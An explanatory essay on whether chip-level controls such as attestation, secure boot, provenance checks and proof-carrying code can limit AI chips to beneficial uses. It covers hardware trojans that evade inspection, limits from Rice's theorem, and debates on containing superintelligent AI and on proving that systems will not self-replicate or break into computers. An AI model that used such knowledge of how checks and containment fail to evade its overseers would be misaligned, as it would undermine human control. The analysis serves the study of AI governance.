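# Can hardware controls ensure that AI chips are used only for beneficial AI?

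## What is an AI chip, and who decides what it computes?

An AI chip is a processor that performs the large matrix calculations artificial intelligence models depend on. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Others, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units, are more specialised accelerators. The US firm NVIDIA leads the market. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres to train and run AI models. Because advanced AI needs so many chips, and so few companies can make them, some governments and researchers hope to govern AI by restricting who may buy the chips or by having manufacturers add features that monitor or limit what owners do with them. Whether such controls could confine chips to beneficial AI depends partly on what a chip does and who decides what it computes.

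### The arithmetic

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply two of them, a chip takes a row from the first and a column from the second, multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds up the products:

```
| 1  2 |     | 5  6 |     | 19  22 |
| 3  4 |  ×  | 7  8 |  =  | 43  50 |
```

The 19 comes from 1 × 5 + 2 × 7, and three similar sums fill the rest of the answer. The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one step of arithmetic on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or very small values. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the number of "multiply-adds" needed to multiply a grid of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns as M × N × K. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so this example takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 FLOPs.

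Compute is the amount of such arithmetic that a task needs or a machine can supply. It grows quickly with the size of the grids. Two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns each, a size that NVIDIA uses as an example, take about 1.1 trillion FLOP to multiply. The A100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2020, has 108 processing units that together reach at most 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, so at top speed it would finish the job in about three and a half thousandths of a second. Real programs fall short of that peak, often because numbers arrive too slowly from memory. (A total in FLOP and a speed in FLOP per second are different things, though engineers often write "FLOPS" for both.)

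In a neural network, the first grid typically holds the model's parameters and the second holds the data. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Inference runs the finished model on new data without changing the parameters. Most of the computation in both is matrix multiplication. NVIDIA told shareholders in its *Annual Review* (2026) that inference had overtaken training as the main workload.

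Batch size, the number of items a chip processes at once, can determine whether arithmetic speed or memory speed limits a given layer of a network. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the chip's arithmetic speed limits a layer with 4,096 outputs when it processes 512 items at once, and memory speed limits the same layer when it processes one. These patterns don't reliably distinguish training from inference, because a busy chatbot service can also process many customers' requests together.

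### One operation, many purposes

The small grids above don't show what their numbers represent, and the answer is 19, 22, 43 and 50 regardless. In a chatbot, the 5, 6, 7 and 8 would encode fragments of text. In a program that predicts protein shapes, they would encode amino acids, and in an AI weather model, temperatures and pressures. A physicist in weapons research might fill the first grid with the coefficients of a simulation.

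Programs combine matrix multiplication with other operations in varying proportions, so a chip's workload can differ from one program to another. Designers still build one set of circuits for all of them. NVIDIA introduced its Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply small blocks of a matrix, for both machine learning and scientific applications. The company says its products support 6,000 applications, and the uses it describes to investors include fraud detection, self-driving cars, drug discovery and climate forecasting.

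Two supercomputers planned for Los Alamos National Laboratory show how the same kind of chip can serve different purposes. The laboratory announced the machines, called Mission and Vision, in October 2025 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both on the same computer architecture, with the same generation of NVIDIA processors, and the laboratory expects their AI capabilities to be similar. Mission will run only classified work, which the laboratory describes as "national security science", for the agency that looks after the US nuclear weapons stockpile. Vision will run unclassified research, including materials science, energy modelling and biomedicine. *NNSA announces new supercomputer plans for Los Alamos* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026) reports that the machines should start running in 2027 and 2028. An inspector who compared a GPU from each would presumably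 find that they were the same product. The machines will differ in who may log in and which programs those users may run.

Export lawyers call goods dual-use if they have both civilian and military applications. Writers on AI often use the term more broadly, for anything that can serve both benign and harmful ends. The broader sense is more useful for AI chips because civilians, such as fraudsters and hackers, can also use them to do harm.

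### From program to chip

Several layers of software lie between a user's purpose and the chip's arithmetic. A programmer usually writes in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each matrix multiplication to a library. NVIDIA's library, cuBLAS, uses the matrices' dimensions to pick an efficient way to divide them into tiles, which the processing units work through in parallel. The driver, which is software on the host computer, sends the instructions to the GPU. Firmware, low-level software that normally comes from the manufacturer, starts the chip and manages its operation.

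All of these layers can process a multiplication correctly without any information about its purpose. Advocates of hardware controls are most interested in firmware, because the manufacturer writes it and can retain some influence over it after the sale. Firmware can also help produce an attestation, a signed report of the chip's identity and the software it has loaded.

### The route of one chip

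The H100, for example, is a GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. NVIDIA's engineers decided which instructions it would accept, how fast it would run and which security features its circuits and firmware would include. They made these decisions for a whole market, long before most of the programs that run on it were written.

NVIDIA owns no chip factories. It sends the design to TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC controls about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. TSMC decides how to manufacture the circuits and knows their geometry in minute detail. By Epoch AI's estimate, it makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Packaging, the step that joins the die to stacks of fast memory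 from SK Hynix, Micron or Samsung, follows about eight weeks later. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 percent as well. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble and test the products. Together, these few companies determine nearly everything physical about the chip without needing to know what it will compute.

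A server maker decides how many GPUs go into one machine and how they connect, and a distributor decides which orders to fill. Each knows its own customer, but that customer may resell the hardware. NVIDIA told investors that many of its end customers buy through several intermediaries, and that its products also reach an unauthorised "gray market". Smugglers can take advantage of the same layers of resale. NVIDIA has the strongest commercial reasons to know where its end customers are, but even it has to estimate. *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, attributes 76 percent of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers to end customers in the United States and Europe.

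The data-centre owner decides where the chip sits, how much electricity it gets and who may use it. The owner often rents the chip out, sometimes to a tenant in another country. A large example is Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It grew out of the ambitions of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to Shah's *SpaceX to grant Anthropic access to its Colossus AI supercomputer* (2026). SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced that Anthropic, a competing AI developer, would get access to the site and its more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs. By June, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) listed SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as their user.

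So a different company now chose the programs that ran on the chips already in place. This could happen again soon, because either party can leave the contract on 90 days' notice, even though it runs to May 2029, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*.

Anthropic, the tenant, planned to use the extra capacity for paying subscribers to its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic picks the model and sets the rules for its use, but a subscriber's request determines what the chips work on for the next few seconds. The building's owner knows who rents it and how much power it draws. Anthropic knows far more because it runs the model, but neither can be sure what the subscriber will do with the answer.

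### How much the designer knows

NVIDIA acknowledges limits to what it knows about how its chips are used. Some years ago, people began using its gaming GPUs to mine digital currencies such as Ethereum, which caused sharp swings in demand. NVIDIA still tells investors that it cannot estimate with reasonable precision how much demand came from mining, then or now. If it struggles to measure one conspicuous use across its whole market, it is unlikely to know how a single chip is used after passing through three resellers. The legal notice at the end of NVIDIA's technical guide also makes the customer solely responsible for checking that a product suits the planned application. That clause covers technical fitness and liability, not ethics, but it assigns the duty to the party that knows the planned use.

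Some chip designers, however, are closely involved in how their chips are used. Google designs chips, rents out computing power and trains its own models, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats such overlapping roles as common in the industry. NVIDIA's engineers help large customers tune their training runs, and they designed the Los Alamos machines together with the laboratory. The startup Taalas goes further and etches one particular AI model into the silicon. The resulting chip can run no other model, though users still choose the prompts.

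For ordinary programmable chips, though, the hardware still comes first and the program last. This order makes hardware controls appealing, because so few companies are involved in the early stages. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the usual argument for such controls: large clusters of chips are hard to hide, a seller can withhold a chip in a way that nobody can withhold an algorithm, officials can measure computing power, and a few firms dominate the key steps of production. At the programming end, NVIDIA counts more than 7.5 million developers who use its software tools. Cloud companies are in between, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses the idea that they could serve as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They are also few in number. The top three hold 63 percent of the cloud infrastructure market, according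 to *Artificial Intelligence*.

All of these advantages concern how much compute exists and who holds it, not what a program does. This distinction already matters commercially, because NVIDIA has warned investors that the US government may require mechanisms that throttle or disable a GPU after detecting an unauthorised configuration, location or use. Configuration and location are facts about the machine, but use depends on the person running it, perhaps years after the engineers have finished their work. Can anything that a designer, a manufacturer or a government fixes in advance constrain what that person does?

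## What do specification, validation and provenance prove about a chip?

Before a chip leaves the factory, its makers can check its arithmetic, give it an identity and limit which firmware it will accept. Evidence from these and later steps can support four claims: the chip behaves as specified, it is genuine and unaltered, it is in a given place, and it runs a given program.

None of these claims implies the next. A processor with a hidden extra circuit could pass every arithmetic test. A genuine H100 can be smuggled to another country, and one that never leaves its approved data centre will run whatever its tenant loads. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats location, workload and the connections between chips as separate things to verify, each with its own technology.

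### Specification and the Pentium bug

A specification states how a chip must respond to each instruction. Validation means checking that it does, by testing or mathematical proof. For arithmetic on fractions, most processors follow IEEE 754, a 1985 standard that requires basic operations to be accurate to the last binary digit. Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, broke this rule on very rare divisions.

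The Pentium did long division in base four. At each step it used the leading digits of the divisor and the remainder to look up the next digit of the answer in a 2,048-cell table. That digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the negative digits let the chip correct a slight overestimate at the next step. But five cells contained a 0 where they should have contained a 2, and the chip could not recover from that error.

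The mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the problem in 1994 when his Pentium gave the wrong value for 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441. Tim Coe, an engineer who worked out the fault from the wrong answers alone, found a worse case, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, for which the Pentium gave about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) estimates that the flaw affected about one random division in 9 billion. Intel had found it in its own tests months before Nicely did and considered it trivial, but customers disagreed, and the company eventually replaced the chips at a cost of $475 million.

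Intel blamed a script that had left five entries out of the table. Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope, reconstructed the table from the pattern of transistors and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. The missing entries lie along a boundary that someone seems to have calculated wrongly. If he is right, the circuit matched a table that was already wrong, and checking the circuit against the table would have found no error.

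More testing would not have solved the general problem. Harrison (2006) points out in *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel* that an adder has 2^160 possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take more than 10^31 years. Intel therefore invested in formal verification, in which engineers prove that a design gives the right answer for every input. One method, symbolic simulation, runs a model of the circuit on letters instead of numbers. If two input wires carry *a* and *b*, an output wire might carry the formula "*a* and not *b*". Software then compares that formula with the specification, and this single comparison covers every value of *a* and *b*.

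By 2006 this was standard practice for floating-point circuits at Intel. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues went further in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, using proof instead of most testing for the entire section of a processor that carries out its more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction. The work took about twenty person-years. Simulation was a weak alternative because a model of the full chip ran at two or three cycles per second, while the real chip ran at 2.66 billion.

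Three bugs still reached the first silicon, the fewest for any section of that chip. One was in logic that the team had not yet verified. Another was missed because the formal specification wrongly treated a condition as irrelevant. The third was an error in an agreed protocol, which the circuit followed correctly. A proof shows only that a circuit meets its specification, and specifications for arithmetic don't cover what the numbers are used for.

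### Circuits that nobody ordered

Formal verification checks a chip's design, but someone could alter the design file before a foundry turns it into silicon. A malicious change to a chip's circuits, called a hardware trojan, can stay dormant until it receives a rare combination of inputs, so ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger it.

One defence is to photograph the finished circuits and compare them with the design. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes a 2023 test of this method on four chips, using an electron microscope. The researchers could not tamper with finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the design files instead and looked for the mismatches. They found 37, and all three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometre process. The method also raised only about 500 false alarms across more than 1.5 million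 standard cells, the small ready-made logic circuits that designers combine into a chip.

Better microscopes may not be enough to close the gap. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the same images and found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same from the back of the chip. Most pairs were logical opposites, so one cell outputs a 1 when the other outputs a 0. Swapping a few of these cells can be enough to create a backdoor. The team designed one this way for Ibex, a small open-source processor, that gives an attacker privileges they shouldn't have. Lookalike pairs were more common in the smaller processes, which is discouraging because TSMC makes the H100 with a far finer process than any of the four. But Dorschel and colleagues think designers can avoid the ambiguous cells with little overhead, and more expensive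 imaging might tell some of them apart.

High-resolution inspection of this kind also destroys the chip. A buyer can inspect a sample of chips to draw conclusions about the batch, but cannot use this method to check the chip that goes into the server.

An insider at the design company could plant a trojan even earlier. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) generated trojan-like patterns in realistically large designs, and the leading detection models they tried failed to find them. Researchers planted all the trojans in these studies, so the results show how hard trojans are to detect, but not how often anyone plants them in practice.

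### Where a chip came from

Provenance is the record of where a chip came from and who has held it. Companies used to send employees to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This is expensive for millions of chips, and custody records depend on the honesty of whoever fills them in. Serial numbers help match a chip to its paperwork, but a counterfeiter can print a real chip's number on a fake.

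A cryptographic key is much harder to copy. The manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and certifies a matching public key. To check the chip, an inspector sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip signs the nonce with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. A fake fails this check because it lacks the private key, and a recording of an earlier answer fails because the nonce has changed.

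The German chipmaker Infineon compared the two approaches in 2020. Programming its chips in guarded rooms at a subcontractor would have raised the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5, so the company chose to rely on keys it installs at the factory. A buyer can now confirm that a chip came from Infineon and check its memory for anything that shouldn't be there, without trusting each firm that handled it.

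Manufacturing also leaves small physical differences between chips of the same model. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses differences in the timing of a GPU's memory as a fingerprint, which requires no secret from the manufacturer. (The same paper combines the fingerprint with a location check.)

Keys and fingerprints travel with the chip, so it can pass authenticity tests anywhere. Scott Best of the chip-security firm Rambus gave *Semiconductor Engineering* the example of a system that someone picks up in Canada and flies to North Korea. The new owner may not care about its paperwork, and the system would still pass every authenticity test. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* notes that NVIDIA's attestation establishes which device is responding but not where it is.

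### Secure boot and attestation

An identity key proves little about what a chip is running. Secure boot and attestation address that problem in different ways. Secure boot makes a chip refuse firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, while attestation produces a signed report of what the chip has loaded, for someone else to judge. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced both processes on the H100. Slightly simplified, they work like this:

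1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip's fuses, where nobody can rewrite it.
2. When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware. Each piece that passes helps to check the next, and a piece with a bad signature does not run.
3. The GPU measures what it has loaded. It puts each component through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string.
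4. The GPU collects the hashes in a report of 64 records, adds the verifier's nonce and signs the result. The signing key is one that it derives from its fused secret and its firmware measurements.
5. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from that signing key up to NVIDIA, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and checks the signature on the report.
6. The verifier compares the hashes with the correct values, which NVIDIA publishes. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

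Someone else decides what to do next. IETF's *RFC 9334*, an internet standards document, calls that party the "relying party" and gives the example of a bank whose system refuses to transact with a computer until it receives confirmation that the computer is in a good state.

A signature check alone would accept old firmware with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the usual remedy, rollback protection, in which the chip stores a minimum version number and rejects anything older. Attackers have other ways to defeat secure boot and forge reports, but the limits that matter here apply even when secure boot and reporting work as intended.

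The first limit is that the verifier has to trust NVIDIA, which installs the key, signs the firmware and decides which hashes count as correct. (NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar combination of roles for the company's networking products.) Outsiders can't easily check NVIDIA's work because most of the relevant code is secret. Gu and colleagues had to piece their account together from patents, a forum post and intercepted messages. Caliptra and OpenTitan offer an alternative by publishing designs for a root of trust, the small circuit that anchors secure boot and attestation, so that anyone can look for flaws. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, while Google and the non-profit lowRISC developed OpenTitan with partners. A published design doesn't show whether a foundry built it without changes, so trojans remain a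 problem.

A chip can also fail a check when nobody has tampered with it. Some H100-generation GPUs have a faulty memory channel permanently switched off, a legitimate repair that changes their measurements. NVIDIA warned customers that older drivers would report a mismatch on these GPUs.

### Attesting the customer's program

The report in the steps above covers the GPU's firmware and settings. A customer's program starts on the server's main processor, which sends work to the GPU, so identifying that program requires a second report.

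Recent Intel and AMD processors can produce signed evidence of the software they load. They run the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, a sealed environment whose memory the server's owner cannot read. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, explains that without this evidence, a dishonest host could run a different program and claim that it was the right one. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, introduced with the H100, extends the sealed environment to the GPU and encrypts the data that travels between the processor and the GPU. Intel uses separate verifiers for its own processor and the NVIDIA GPU.

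A company can make access to its secrets depend on the result. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a key server that releases the key to an encrypted disk only if the measurements match the expected values. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* applies the same rule to a server for AI models, where the key server releases a production key only after someone has registered the hash of the software image. If a model's parameters are on the encrypted disk, nobody can use them with an unapproved program.

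This control over a program protects the model's owner but doesn't limit what else the chip can run. A GPU whose software fails the check doesn't receive the key, but it can still run any other program for anyone who brings their own model and data.

How much confidential computing slows a chip now depends heavily on the workload. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Inference slowed by about 1 to 3 percent with good settings and by 30 to 40 percent with standard software. Training across all eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13 percent because the chips had to encrypt the data they sent one another. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, and they did not test its security.

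The technology proves which program has loaded by sealing the program off, which also hides the customer's prompts and the model's answers from the owner of the data centre. If a government wanted data-centre owners to observe how chips are used, those owners would be able to see less than before.

### Two chips, one report

Suppose two laboratories each rent an H100 and load the same signed program, an AI model that designs proteins. One wants to make a vaccine, so it enters a viral surface protein and asks for a more stable version. The other wants to poison people and asks for a variant of a toxin. Both chips are genuine and have correct firmware, and a verifier requests reports from each.

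NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything that the company's verifier can report about a GPU. The current version has 31 detailed entries, on matters such as certificates, firmware measurements, software versions and the chip's identity. Combined with a report from the main processor, the results might look like this:

| Item | Vaccine laboratory | Toxin laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model | H100 | H100 |
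| Unique identity of the chip | Chip A | Chip B |
| Driver version | 550.90.07 | 550.90.07 |
| Secure boot enabled | True | True |
| Debugging facilities | Disabled | Disabled |
| Firmware measurements match | Success | Success |
| Hash of the protein-design software | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Protein that the user entered | No entry | No entry |
| Purpose | No entry | No entry |

The two reports differ only in the identity of the chip, which would also differ between two vaccine laboratories. Both reports are correct, because the verifier asked whether an approved program was running on a sound and genuine chip, and in both cases it was.

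A verifier could also ask for a record of the input. AMD's reports have a field that the customer's software can fill, so the program could add a hash of each protein it received. The two hashes would then differ, but a hash doesn't reveal what a protein does. Someone would have to read the protein sequence, and even that might not reveal the laboratory's purpose. The vaccines against tetanus and diphtheria contain inactivated toxins, so a laboratory that enters a toxin could be working on a vaccine or on something harmful.

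Computer scientists distinguished a program's identity from its behaviour long before anyone proposed governing AI chips. Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, argued for attesting a system's properties rather than its exact configuration. Bechtold (2005), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, described a related proposal by Vivek Haldar and his co-authors and agreed with its premise that the aim is to learn whether a program behaves maliciously. Attesting properties works best for those that hold whoever is using the program, such as never sending files over the network. The protein model has the same properties in both laboratories, so attestation can identify the model but not its users' different purposes.

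The model's developer could add a filter to reject dangerous proteins and give the new version its own signature and hash. Attestation would then prove that both laboratories had loaded the filter, but not that the filter could recognise a toxin.

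## Could a chip tell beneficial computation from harmful computation?

Suppose a company maintains open-source software that thousands of hospitals use. It rents a GPU and has an AI model search the code for security flaws. A criminal rents a GPU of the same type, loads the same model with the same settings and searches the same code. Both chips perform the same multiplications and produce the same list of flaws. The company fixes them, while the criminal uses them to break into hospitals that are slow to update.

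Unlike the vaccine and toxin laboratories, which entered different proteins, these two customers run the same computation on the same data, so inspecting their chips could not show which job was harmful. The harm depends on what each customer does with the list afterwards. Asking customers to state their purpose wouldn't help much, since the criminal could give the same answer as the company.

Other jobs leave more evidence of their purpose. A request to make smallpox more contagious has few innocent explanations. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) mentions research showing that an AI system for drug discovery could easily be repurposed to propose thousands of highly toxic compounds. That list would worry a chemist, even if a poison-control centre might have a use for it. A chipmaker could therefore try to recognise only programs whose behaviour is plainly dangerous. Even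 this narrower goal runs into a limit that mathematicians proved in the mid-twentieth century.

### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation to properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written, such as "it computes squares" or "it prints a recipe for nerve gas". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

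The proof shows that a perfect checker would also solve the halting problem. Suppose someone has built one that always detects whether a program will print the recipe. Take any program P and any input I, and write a small new program around them:

```
program W:
    run P on input I, and throw away whatever it prints
    print the recipe
```

W goes on to its second line and prints the recipe if P eventually stops, but never gets there if P runs forever. The perfect checker could therefore tell whether P stops by reading the text of W, without running it, and determining whether W prints the recipe. Turing proved that no program can tell whether P stops in every case, so the perfect checker can't exist. The same argument works for other kinds of behaviour if the second line is changed.

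In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Fred Cohen, an early computer virus researcher, found a more direct contradiction. He imagined a perfect virus detector and a program that runs the detector on itself. The program does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus and infects other files if the detector clears it, so the detector is wrong either way.

In the early study of viruses, Cohen also considered detecting them by watching what a program does instead of reading its code. A virus copies and edits files, as ordinary software does, so someone has to define which copying and editing is illegitimate. Cohen's example was a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's text into machine instructions. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, and he called it a legitimate one.

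*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied the theory to AI. The paper drew wide press attention when a journal published it in 2021. It used the same construction as in program W, but replaced the recipe with an instruction that harms humans, and concluded that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will cause harm. It then assumed that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any person, could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Under those assumptions, nobody could guarantee that the machine would be contained.

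### How far the proofs reach

Rice's theorem is about checkers that must handle every possible program, and engineers rarely need such a checker. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, argues that people can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it with proof in mind. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had already accepted that formal verification works for restricted programs, but argued that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't be so restricted. CSER answered that even a very capable AI could be designed not to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary.

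Real chips also have limited memory, while the halting problem assumes unlimited memory. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can be in 2^640,000,000,000 different states. A program that receives no new input must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. In principle, a checker could run the program until one of these happens. That could take far too long, but a time limit makes the question practical. An inspector can find out whether a program does something forbidden within an hour on a given input by running it for an hour on an isolated machine. Many AI workloads are even easier to check, because one pass through a trained network takes a number of steps that is known in advance. However, the inspector learns only about the inputs that were tried.

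Another option is to approve a program only if the checker can prove that it is safe. This never lets a dangerous program through, provided that the definition of "dangerous" is right, but it also rejects some harmless programs. Compilers for many languages already work this way, rejecting a program if one of its lines might add a number to a word, even if that line would never run.

A list of approved programs avoids the theoretical problem, because people judge the programs beforehand and the chip only compares a program's hash with the list. Cohen suggested a different compromise for viruses, which was to tolerate some false alarms and some misses in order to catch many viruses. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and antivirus companies built an industry on compromises of this kind.

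A more intelligent checker would not remove the limit. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. It proves that if a system is safe, and people are entitled to assume so, a human can easily solve some problems that the system cannot, including some in program verification. These definitions are strict, and the paper notes that real deployments could use looser ones.

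All these results assume an exact definition of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues explicitly assume, as a best case, that people can write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a programming language. For AI chips, that assumption is a bigger problem than the halting problem, because a conservative checker can cope with programs that are hard to analyse but still needs a definition of harm to check them against.

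### Hardware that asks for a proof

The most ambitious positive proposal is a chip that runs only programs that come with a proof of safety. It builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the late 1990s. In outline, it works like this:

1. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read and write only its own part of the memory.
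2. A developer writes a program and attaches a mathematical proof that it follows the policy.
3. The computer works out from the program's instructions what would have to be true for it to follow the policy.
4. The computer checks, line by line, that the attached proof establishes exactly that. It refuses to run the program if any line fails.

Suppose a program adds up a list of 100 numbers, which sit in positions 0 to 99. Reading position *i* is risky because a position outside the list, such as 150, would belong to another program. The proof has to show that *i* is always between 0 and 99 when the program reads from the list. It can use the facts that *i* starts at 0 and goes up by one each time, and that the loop ends when *i* reaches 100. The check doesn't depend on who the developer is or whether they are honest. If somebody tampers with the program before it reaches the computer, either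 the proof no longer fits or the altered program still follows the policy.

This arrangement gets around Rice's theorem because the chip only has to check a proof that was found elsewhere. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is quick and mechanical. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of a 300-line checker for the Metamath proof language, whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

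Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the idea to the US Senate in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), he argued that policing the spread of software seems essentially impossible, but that only a few companies can make advanced chips, so the hardware could do the checking. At first it might only require the signature of an authorised software producer, much as web browsers do. Later it would require a proof of safety, removing the need for a licensing authority. He described this as a switch from type A machines, which run anything not known to be malicious, to type B machines, which run only what is known to be safe. He said the change would take a huge effort from governments, industry and users.

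Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, published a fuller version that September. They proposed a global standard for "provably compliant hardware", including GPUs that could not run a program without a valid proof. In one of their scenarios, terrorists try to use AI to design and release a virus. The data centre's GPUs would reject the uncertified AI program, and the DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety.

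Tegmark and Omohundro also gave a reason for calling this the only path to controllable AI of human level or above. Kurt Gödel proved that any statement that holds in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states. So if a safety property of a computer has no proof, they reasoned, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This reasoning is appealing when someone has written down the property and modelled the system correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that the proof is short enough to find or that the property is the one people care about.

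Their plan also has a large practical drawback. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the programs with proofs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. Developers would instead use neural networks to discover useful algorithms, then turn those algorithms into ordinary code. But people buy AI chips mainly for neural networks. Until developers could convert the most capable models this way, a chip with a demanding policy would block most of the jobs its owner bought it for.

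### Nobody has written the specification

Russell told the Senate that nobody knew how to write a useful safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. By December 2023 he was proposing narrower rules, because "safe" was "too general and ill-defined a requirement". Developers would have to prove that their systems would not copy themselves, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. Russell said these conditions were necessary, but that a system could meet them all and still do harm.

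Even the narrower rules depend on facts outside the computer. Whether a sentence is defamatory depends on whether it is true, and whether a login is a break-in depends on whether the account's owner agreed to it. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, centres his criticism on this problem. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and he thinks the physical world is too complicated to turn into one. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about 20 percent of the risk to software.

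Biology is harder still. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, which Dickson describes as roughly the limit of the field at the time. A proof that a strand of DNA could never hurt anyone would have to cover trillions of human cells over years. Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson also uses misinformation as an example, which is closer to the two GPUs at the start of this section. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, and the developer has no way to know which. A genuine photograph can mislead people if it is shown out of context.

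The problem persists even when everything involved is software. One programmer who commented on Dickson's essay thought it realistic to prove that a program does what its developer wants. But to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of ordinary requests, the developer would have to account for every system on the internet that the program might contact.

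Omohundro, who defends the approach, replied to Dickson that the halting problem is irrelevant because engineers would design their systems to be verifiable. He also set a more modest goal of protecting infrastructure, including the hardware that AI runs on, so that people could put hard limits on the computing power available to an AI.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks an AI's outputs against both. A later defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that the world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough to prove that a part won't melt. A proof could also establish that the chance of an accident is at most 1 percent,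 or cover only a short period, after which the AI would need fresh approval. If sensors picked up something that the model had ruled out, a simpler backup system would take over.

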